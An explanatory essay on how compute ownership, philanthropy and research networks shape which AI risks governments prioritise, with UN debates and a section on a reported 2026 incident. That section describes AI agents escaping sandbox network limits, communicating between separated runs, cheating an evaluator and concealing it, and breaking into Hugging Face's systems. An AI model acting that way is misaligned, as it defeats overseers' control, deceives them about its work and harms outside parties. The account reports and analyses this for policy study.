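# Whose AI risks are prioritised: geography and the global framing of concerns about advanced AI

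## Where advanced AI is built and what it means to frame a risk

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for stronger control of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The leaders urged companies to test models before release and UN members to explore a new international institution (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the same week, other governments raised a different fear at the UN General Assembly, that of having too little of the technology. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and DR Congo both warned that the digital divide between rich and poor countries could become a divide in AI, according to a round-up of the speeches by Jahangir and Hendrix (*What Non-Western Governments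 Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

The two groups have different top priorities, but they do not flatly contradict each other, and South Africa belongs to both. Its president signed the call, and three days later its foreign minister told the Assembly that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. Which AI risks governments treat as urgent, and who ranks them, depends partly on how people describe the risks and partly on who owns the technology.

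### The kinds of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to design a pathogen, break into a bank's computers or run a fraud. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a diagnostic tool misreads a scan. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Concentration of power is the danger that AI gives a few companies or governments such a large economic, military or political advantage that nobody else can check them. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation, fraud and exploitative data work (the low-paid labelling and filtering of material that companies use to train their models).

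A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large-scale harm from misuse, accident or loss of control. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though some critics define it more broadly.

These categories overlap because they sort harms by different things. Misuse, accident and loss of control describe how a harm comes about, "present" describes when it happens, and "catastrophic" describes how large it is. A sexual deepfake of a real woman is both misuse and a present harm. State surveillance is a present harm that becomes a concentration of power on a large enough scale. The leaders who signed the September call pointed to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those incidents were small-scale failures of control that had already happened.

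Official lists mix "future" and "present" risks. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), an appeal for binding international limits on AI, named engineered pandemics, disinformation, human rights abuses and loss of control in a single sentence. The UN Scientific Panel, a body of 40 experts from all UN regions that the General Assembly created in August 2025, did something similar in its preliminary report. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel listed the lack of good methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents alongside AI-generated child sexual abuse material and the environmental impact of data centres. Disputes between those who focus on future risks and those who focus on present ones are therefore often, at least partly, about emphasis.

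### Framing, and one chatbot failure seen four ways

Scholars of communication call that kind of emphasis framing. Robert Entman's 1993 essay, which became the standard account, described it as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more prominent. A frame can define a problem, name its causes, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy, though a single speech or article need not do all four. A frame need not contain anything false, since it works as much through what it leaves out as through what it includes.

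In an invented case, a pregnant woman in Tanzania asks a chatbot, in Swahili, whether she can take a common painkiller. The chatbot, made by an American company, replies that any dose is safe. When her sister types the same question in English, it gives a warning and advises her to see a doctor. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, but compared with English it is a low-resource language, meaning that little digital text or other data exists for training and testing AI in it. Four observers could agree on these facts and still describe the failure in four different ways.

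| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fault | A safeguard that works in English fails in Swahili | The company hardly tested the model in Swahili | Careless | Tests in many languages before release, with outside evaluators |
| Discrimination | Swahili speakers get a more dangerous product than English speakers | The company chose whose languages to collect and check | Unjust to a group of people | Audits, legal liability, compensation |
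| AI divide | East Africa lacks the data, chips and specialists to build or test such systems | Long-standing gaps in investment | Unfair between countries | Capacity-building |
| Dependence | Tanzanians take health advice from a system they cannot inspect, alter or replace | A few foreign firms own the models and the hardware | A loss of self-government | Regional models, purchasing rules, joint bargaining with suppliers |

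The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, use, test and govern AI. The usual response is capacity-building, which covers the money, training, computing power and institutions that let a country do these things for itself.

Each remedy falls to different people. Engineers can act on a safety fault, courts and regulators on discrimination, donors and science ministries on the AI divide, and trade or industry ministries on dependence. The remedies can also conflict. If the company responds by blocking all medical questions in Swahili until it has run proper tests, people who see a safety fault will probably count that as progress, but people who see an AI divide will notice that Swahili speakers have lost a service that English speakers keep.

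Evidence sometimes favours one frame over another. If a week of testing before release would have caught the bad medical answer in Swahili, the safety frame explains most of what went wrong. If the company employs nobody who can judge such an answer, and no laboratory in the region has the means to check it either, the AI divide explains more.

The dependence frame covers failures that have not happened yet. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) describe a dilemma for mid-sized economies. If they adopt foreign frontier systems, they risk restrictions on the service, selective withholding of the best capabilities and data theft, and they give up control over how developers build the systems and what values they embed. If they limit their use of these systems, they may fall behind permanently. The researchers propose that such economies pool their compute, energy, talent and data to build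 competitive models together. This looks much harder for a country with little of any of these resources.

According to Chatham House, the more immediate choice for many governments is between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government that downloads a model no longer depends on the developer for access, because the developer cannot take the copy back, but it still depends on chips to run the model.

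### The Global South as a category

Much of this argument concerns the Global South, the mostly lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts the Global South at 88% of the world's population, and a category that large is bound to be rough.

China, which negotiates at the UN alongside the developing countries, builds frontier models. India has an AI industry, and its foreign minister told the Assembly in September that each nation has a right to develop its own models. He also offered AI as part of India's partnerships with the Global South, positioning India as a supplier. Singapore also has an AI industry and is richer per head than most of Europe. The Gulf states have the money to buy chips in bulk. DR Congo, by contrast, contributes minerals, and its prime minister reminded the Assembly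 that AI infrastructure needs cobalt.

The category also does not predict what a government will say about risk. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the call for control.

Averages across the category mislead for the same reason. The World Bank found that middle-income countries other than China and India held 1% of the capacity on the June 2025 list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, although they had 48% of the world's population and 15% of its output. High-income countries held 97%. The list relies on owners to submit their machines, and Chinese operators have largely stopped doing so. This affects China's share far more than the figure for everyone else, so the 1% is probably a fair guide to how little capacity most middle-income countries have.

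### Who holds the compute

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train AI models (build them from data) and then run them to answer users. The newest estimates of its location come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, which traced the chips in October 2026 using customs records and domestic production figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries, including Japan and those in Europe and the Gulf. Africa and Latin America, which have more than a quarter of the world's people, together have 3% of the compute, according to an estimate given by Brookings.

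The American share seems to be rising. Reporting on the same customs study in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 何 (2026) put it at 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026. According to the article, China has about 18% of the chips by number, well above its share of computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and faces export controls on stronger ones.

China's total is also hard to estimate. Epoch AI puts the number of chips smuggled into the country through 2025 at the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

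*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at Oxford, examines which countries host AI chips, because a state may find it easier to impose rules on AI systems when the hardware is on its own territory. The team went through the websites and customer menus of the big cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, and noted where each one offers AI chips. A later round of the census, summarised in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, covered nine American, Chinese and European providers and found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips, in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware suitable for training models, and the other nine had only hardware suited to running them. In South America only Brazil hosted any, and in Africa only South Africa.

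Other accounts of the Oxford data, such as the NZ Herald's, put the total at 32 countries, about 16% of the world's. The discrepancy hardly matters, because on either number more than 150 countries have virtually no compute for training modern AI, as The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* noted.

A larger limitation is that the census records whether a type of chip is present in a place, but not how many there are. The OECD, the club of mostly rich economies that worked with the Oxford researchers on the method, acknowledged this in *The geography of AI compute*. The United States had 26 of the 132 clusters, China 22 and the European Union 27, which are similar counts despite the wide gap between Epoch AI's 72% and 10%. The method also misses private and government-run facilities and small local cloud firms. The census is good evidence of which countries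 have no large public cloud offering AI chips, but a poor guide to how the others rank.

A country can use AI without having an AI data centre. People in nearly 150 countries do so, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), mostly by sending their questions to machines elsewhere. According to the OECD, a country without a data centre gives up some speed, any jobs and investment the centre would bring, and legal authority over the hardware.

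Most data centres store files and run websites, so they can't substitute for an AI data centre. Africa has more than 140 data centres, 64 of them in South Africa, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), but South Africa is the only African country where the Oxford team found the big providers offering AI chips. Unreliable electricity is part of the explanation. An AI data centre needs a lot of steady power, and much of West and Central Africa has blackouts every day.

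Location and ownership also differ. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) split the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which ones each country's companies hold and which take place in that country. Swiss companies hold nine elements, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for other firms. Liu and Turobov caution that neither ownership nor location alone gives a government control.

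Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud firms, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Decoder reported that American companies run 87 of the AI clusters in the Oxford data, which would put about sixty of them outside the United States. The Oxford researchers reserved their highest grade of "compute sovereignty" for places where a domestic company runs the data centre, and only the United States, China and a handful of European countries reached it.

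Even fewer companies supply the chips that advanced AI runs on. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The companies that develop frontier models do not always own the computers they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what those two American developers earn from AI. Dror Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, found in August 2026 that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. His chart covers the models in that database and does not measure a country's whole ability in AI. For example,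 a small team in Nairobi that adapted an open-weight model to give better medical answers in Swahili would probably not appear on it.

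## How concern about advanced AI spread from a few institutions

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than any organisation devoted to it. In a 1960 essay, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines grew more capable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. For the next forty years the idea stayed mostly in essays and science fiction. People began to work on it for a living only after 2000, and most of them worked in or near three university towns.

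### Founders, books and letters

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. At Cambridge, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. These institutions were small. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, but by then many of its former staff had moved to AI companies, governments and newer research groups.

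Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to general readers. He reasoned that a system far more capable than people could pursue a badly chosen goal without people being able to stop it, and that its makers might get only one chance to choose the goal well.

Open letters then gave the argument credibility by showing who supported it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that Tallinn had also co-founded, published a letter on research priorities for safe AI, and thousands of researchers signed it. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants in the same month. In its next well-known letter, in March 2023, the institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none of the leading ones did. Two months later the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that ranked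 the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement explained little of the argument, but ministers who would never read *Superintelligence* could see who accepted its concerns.

### The money and the community

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its staff began funding the field in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the risks of rapid AI progress seriously, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). They first funded training and young research centres, because there were too few people to hire. An early grant of $250,000 in 2019 went to a student side project for retraining software engineers, which had five fellows in its first cohort.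 The project became MATS, which now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes.

Researchers built much of this field outside ordinary academia, leaving behind its baggage and perhaps some of its strengths, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the community as a merger of several overlapping groups: effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers; longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future; and people who study existential risk. They argue that together these groups form an "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

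Ahmed and colleagues studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, each of which reinforces the others. Career advice steers graduates towards jobs in the field, forecasts estimate when the danger might arrive, and prizes pay outsiders to work on questions that insiders have chosen. Their paper opens with an imagined American student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on safety papers that other members have posted to the forums. Because people like her end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, the community continues to influence how these institutions think about AI.

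The study is good evidence that an organised community formed around the belief, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true, since cancer research also has charities, fellowships and prizes. The researchers chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so the study can't show that AI safety is more closed or self-confirming than AI ethics, which focuses on present harms.

The dependence on a few donors is easier to establish. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums to the same causes through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that year. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation and its main donors were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and that others could correct their blind spots. It also estimates that climate philanthropy,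 at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024, which would put AI safety giving at about $450–750 million.

The sums have grown since. Coefficient's grants for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The public list for its whole AI fund shows $324.3 million in 2025 and $240.6 million in the first part of 2026, according to Manifund, an online grant-making platform. The next largest donors are also in rich countries. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that relies partly on guesswork, reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed a total of $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, and Tallinn's fund typically gives $30–40 million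 a year.

None of these totals shows where the recipients are. Someone could work this out grant by grant from the public lists, but nobody appears to have published a figure for Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Coefficient's staff think the origin of money matters in policy work, and wrote that a group working on European policy benefits from having recognisably European funders. The same reasoning applies to a group in Nairobi or São Paulo, which would have far fewer local donors.

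The same philanthropy, Coefficient, also funds Epoch AI, whose estimates of the world's compute are the most detailed available, and the Georgetown University centre whose Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts safety research. This funding is a weak reason to doubt the numbers, since others can check the methods, but it probably influences what gets counted.

### Who does the research

No reliable count of AI safety researchers by country seems to exist. Counts of published articles are the nearest substitute, and ETO's *AI safety* gives them for 2019 to 2024.

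| Country | Safety articles | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most-cited articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 13.0 |

India's annual output grew by 1,481% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States, so the field is less American than it was. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten.

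ETO defines safety very broadly, and much of what it includes would not count as work on catastrophic risk in Berkeley. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model selects the articles, with some errors, from those with English titles and abstracts. An earlier edition, covering 2018 to 2023, put the US share of all safety articles at 30%. Moving the window by one year should not have cut that to 21%. The underlying data or method probably changed as well, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

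Early work on AI ethics came from a similar set of countries. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, then at ETH Zurich, collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from around the world. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of them. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The guidelines dealt mostly with matters such as transparency, fairness and privacy, which suggests that rich countries dominated early discussion of AI in general, not only discussion of advanced AI.

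### Courses, fellowships and local groups

Training programmes spread the concern beyond the institutions where it began. BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that Coefficient supports, teaches AI safety online and had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, some of whom now work at the United Nations, the British government's AI institute and the big AI companies. Online courses are cheap to offer in other countries. A local organiser can start a national group by gathering a dozen people to work through the same readings, and people in many countries have done so.

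The ILINA Program in Nairobi, founded by the Kenyan lawyer Cecil Abungu, trains young African researchers to work on the risks of highly capable AI, especially on law and policy. AI Safety South Africa runs courses and supports research from Cape Town. In Brazil, Condor Camp brought university students together for residential courses on catastrophic risks. Impact Academy, which recruits heavily in India, set up a fellowship to place engineers with established safety groups, including Russell's centre in Berkeley.

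These programmes spread ideas to other regions, and quite often they also draw people from those regions to the main centres of AI research. A student in Cape Town or Bangalore who wants to do technical work on frontier models will find most of the jobs, mentors and computers in San Francisco or London. Governance research needs less equipment, so it is easier to do from Nairobi, which may be why ILINA tends towards it.

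The author list of the white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) shows the same movement between institutions. Most of its 25 authors listed African institutions, but Abungu listed Cambridge and two others listed Oxford. People who move between Nairobi and Cambridge can bring objections as well as doctrines, and the paper contains many objections, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were just passing on the old centres' views.

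### Governments take it up

From late 2023 governments also helped spread the concern. The United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. An institute provides a budget and civil servants to work on these risks, and gives them a reason to contact colleagues abroad. It also sustains government attention through a change of minister better than a speech does.

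In November 2024 the institutes held the first meeting of an international network, whose founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and had no institute. Segun and colleagues still found none in Africa in August 2025. Many governments also lack more basic resources, such as teams that respond to computer security incidents. High-income countries have 500 of these teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in November 2026.

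Meanwhile, the wealthy members were moving away from the word "safety". In 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the members also removed "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name. A government that adopted the original model in 2026 would therefore be using one that its creators had already revised.

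The International AI Safety Report involved more countries than the network did. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, as a shared summary of the science. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who has become one of the field's most prominent critics. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members to the first edition's advisory panel. The countries included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, as well as China and the United States.

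Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts of the report, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. A nomination gives a government an early look at the evidence and someone at home who can explain it. It gives much less influence over which questions the report addresses, because the report covers the risks of general-purpose AI and leaves out issues such as whether a country can afford the technology. Members of the UN Scientific Panel, by contrast, write as well as advise.

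### China's own research on frontier risk

Some senior experts in China worry about catastrophic AI risk, which challenges the view that it is a Western preoccupation. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. It includes experts on both sides who worried about systems escaping human control and about AI that rapidly improves itself. These statements show that some people in senior posts hold such concerns, but not how common the concerns are among Chinese researchers or officials.

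Some Chinese scientists have publicly raised concerns about advanced AI. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Two months earlier, he and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Since October 2023, Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, have joined Bengio and Russell in convening the International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings of senior scientists that end with a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of things no AI system should do, including copying itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

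Chinese institutions, as well as individuals, are working on these risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, publishes regular surveys of Chinese safety work. In 2025 it reported that Chinese groups' monthly output of papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year. It also wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer of large models. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutes launched a joint association as a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. A national standards committee had already listed the danger of AI escaping human control in its first official AI safety framework, in September 2024, and it expanded on this in a second version a year later.

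This only partly shows that the concern arose independently in China. Yao spent most of his career at American universities before he moved to Tsinghua, Concordia's founder had an affiliation with Oxford's researchers on AI governance, and a Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* had been on sale for years. Much of the argument probably spread through the same professional networks. But the Chinese government has no reason to write loss of control into its standards to please American philanthropists. Officials who want to keep control over the rest of the country's affairs also have an obvious motive to keep control over AI.

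The Chinese government says much less about frontier risk to poorer countries. Chen (2026) reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that it courted the Global South at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 by offering training, infrastructure and a bigger say in global rules. A former president of Mongolia told the same conference that countries must be able to seize the opportunities before anyone regulates. A government that judged Chinese thinking by that event could easily conclude that frontier risk was an American concern.

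### Adopted or adapted?

In a 2004 article, the political scientist Amitav Acharya argued that local actors adapt foreign ideas by removing what clashes with their existing beliefs and attaching the rest to something they already value. He called this process norm localisation. The spread described so far could be simple diffusion, in which people at the centre teach, people elsewhere learn and the idea changes little, but Acharya argued that this model makes the learners too passive.

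Acharya's evidence came from how South-East Asian governments responded to two ideas in the 1990s. They adapted cooperative security, under which potential rivals meet regularly to build trust, to their habit of informal diplomacy by consensus, and this led to the ASEAN Regional Forum. They rejected humanitarian intervention because it conflicted with their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. The governments' response depended more on how well an idea could be fitted to local beliefs than on how hard outsiders pushed it.

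The simple diffusion model predicts that researchers and governments outside the original centres will rank roughly the same AI risks in roughly the same order. The localisation model predicts that the vocabulary and institutions will look familiar but their contents will differ, and that respected local people will make the changes.

Most of the policy evidence fits localisation. Segun and colleagues used the three categories of the International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunction and wider "systemic" risks) to classify African cases such as police facial recognition in Uganda. Under malicious use they added the influence of American and Chinese companies over African infrastructure, which they tied to a long history of foreign control. India announced a safety institute in January 2025, taking the name from abroad but choosing much of the programme itself, including work on problems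 such as bias and deepfakes.

Pakistan's foreign minister did the same in one sentence at the Security Council in September 2026. He took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but said "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix quote him. Nigeria's response is closer to the case of humanitarian intervention. Its vice-president, delivering the president's statement to the General Assembly, refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia".

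Simple diffusion better explains the training programmes, where people in many countries read the same texts in the same order. It also fits the call for control of frontier models that Finland and Norway launched in September, since 32 states had signed the same text by 20 November. Their signatures are weak evidence of their motives, though. One president may fear losing control of AI, another may want a seat in whatever institution follows, and a third may be returning a favour to Finland.

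Almost any mixture of foreign and local elements can pass for localisation, so the theory is hard to refute unless someone states in advance what would count against it. It also assumes that local people choose freely what to keep. When a group depends on grants from the field's founders, an outsider can't easily tell whether its stated concerns are sincere or adopted to win funding, and the lack of funding figures by country makes this harder to check.

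Acharya later described a different process, norm subsidiarity, in which weaker states make their own rules to protect themselves from domination or neglect by stronger ones. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping and the African paper's stress on sovereignty both have elements of this. For much of the Global South, the best description is probably localisation that is partly defensive.

### From three leaders to 135

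By 2026, AI had become one of the most common subjects at the United Nations. At that year's General Assembly high-level week in New York, 135 national leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) attributes these figures to Gill.

The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave a slightly lower count. He said that 128 delegations had raised AI in the Assembly Hall, up from five delegations four years earlier, and that more had discussed it than climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the 194 speakers. Gill's total may be higher because the week includes meetings outside the main debate, such as the Security Council session where Pakistan's minister spoke.

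The timing of the rise suggests that concern also spread through events that no charity funded. The Digital Watch Observatory counted 39 speeches that featured AI in September 2023, up from Rahman's count of five the year before, and attributed the growth mainly to the launch of ChatGPT. Before the 2026 session, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Security Council met the same day for its first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. The incidents persuaded people who had never heard of Bostrom, whose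 readers already had a vocabulary for such events.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has used some of that vocabulary. Days before the session opened, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

A count of speakers who mention AI is a poor measure of how many fear catastrophe. Even in 2023, speeches ranged from Israeli and British calls for serious global action to outright dismissal by Malta, according to the transcripts in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*. In 2026, South Korea's president proposed a global "basic society" in which everyone would share the benefits of AI, Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention, and Javier Milei of Argentina argued against regulating AI in advance. A tally of mentions counts Milei's speech the same as a warning about extinction. Separating them would mean reading all 194 speeches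 and recording which harm, if any, each speaker feared, and nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

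## The view that catastrophic AI risk is shared by every country

Most governments have no frontier AI company to supervise, and they have plenty of other things to worry about. People who think these governments should worry about catastrophic AI risk anyway usually reason as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause harm on a global scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control.
2. Much of that harm would cross borders.
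3. Countries that do not build advanced AI are less able to respond when it goes wrong.
4. Those countries therefore have at least as much reason to care about the risk as the countries that build it.

This conclusion is about how countries compare with each other. It does not rank AI against malaria or debt within any one country, so a finance minister in Malawi could accept all of it and still spend next year's money on clinics. It also does not establish whether caring about the risk would do any good, since a country can be badly exposed to a danger and unable to reduce it.

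People differ widely in how confident they are in the claim about global harm. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, is near the confident end. It warns that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. A much weaker claim would support the argument, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing millions of lives would be reason enough for any government to take an interest. Someone who puts the chance at practically zero will still reject this step.

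Whether the harm would cross borders depends on its type. An engineered pathogen travels with people and would reach even countries with hardly any computers. An attack on widely used software does most damage where hospitals, banks and power grids depend on that software, so a district whose clinics keep paper records is partly protected. But if an attack closed ports or payment systems in rich countries, places that import their food and fuel would probably feel the effects within weeks.

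### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of control so far happened between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) on cybersecurity work. The agents got round restrictions on their network access, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

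*OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and says OpenAI did not notice for days. Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder and disclosed this on 16 July, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own. The agents had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had found no sign that they had altered its public models but was still checking whether they had reached partners' or customers' data.

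The Panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

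The Panel draws two kinds of lesson from the incident and from wider research. The more ordinary lessons are that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. The Panel considers the lessons about training graver. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent may learn to get those scores in a way nobody wanted, or to interfere with the scoring itself. The Panel infers that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Greater capability also helps agents find loopholes and hide their activity, so people might not be able to stop later agents even though they stopped these.

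The Panel is more tentative about the international side. It suggests that a local failure could spread across companies and countries, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It also points out that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, which is a practical reason for governments to pool their reports.

The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it does not accept this uncertainty as a reason for comfort. Its mandate rules out recommendations, but it reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems and leaves the choice to governments. The press release uses stronger language than the Panel's refusal to estimate the likelihood of the worst outcome would suggest, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

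The incident is good evidence that agents can escape their limits and work inside another company's systems before their developer notices, but it is much weaker evidence of global harm. The theft of a few credentials is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the Panel connects the two by reasoning about agents that do not exist yet. The case that Australia's prime minister disclosed two days after the brief is more direct evidence of harm across borders, because an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's database.

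In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the whole reading. They argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models, and so pushed aside the familiar remedy of holding companies liable. They also ask why the Panel chose this case for its first brief and complain that the Panel's workings are opaque. They have a point about emphasis, since the press release gives the neglected security practices one sentence before turning to the "more insidious" problem. But the two explanations are compatible, because a company can be careless with a system that has also learned to cheat.

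The argument for shared risk still holds if this objection is correct, because a careless company in San Francisco can harm people in Lagos as easily as a misaligned agent can. But if the main problem is corporate conduct, the remedy changes. A country without AI companies would need a way to sue foreign ones and collect damages, which better science about agents would not provide.

### Who can respond

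Gill, the UN's technology envoy, compared the 500 incident response teams in high-income countries with the six in low-income countries to show that risks spread further than the capacity to deal with them. These teams trace intrusions, stop them and warn others. Global Issues reported him as saying that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for security breaches. The World Bank, which supplied the team figures, classes about 25 countries as low-income and nearly 90 economies as high-income, so there are between five and six teams for each high-income economy and one for every four low-income countries.

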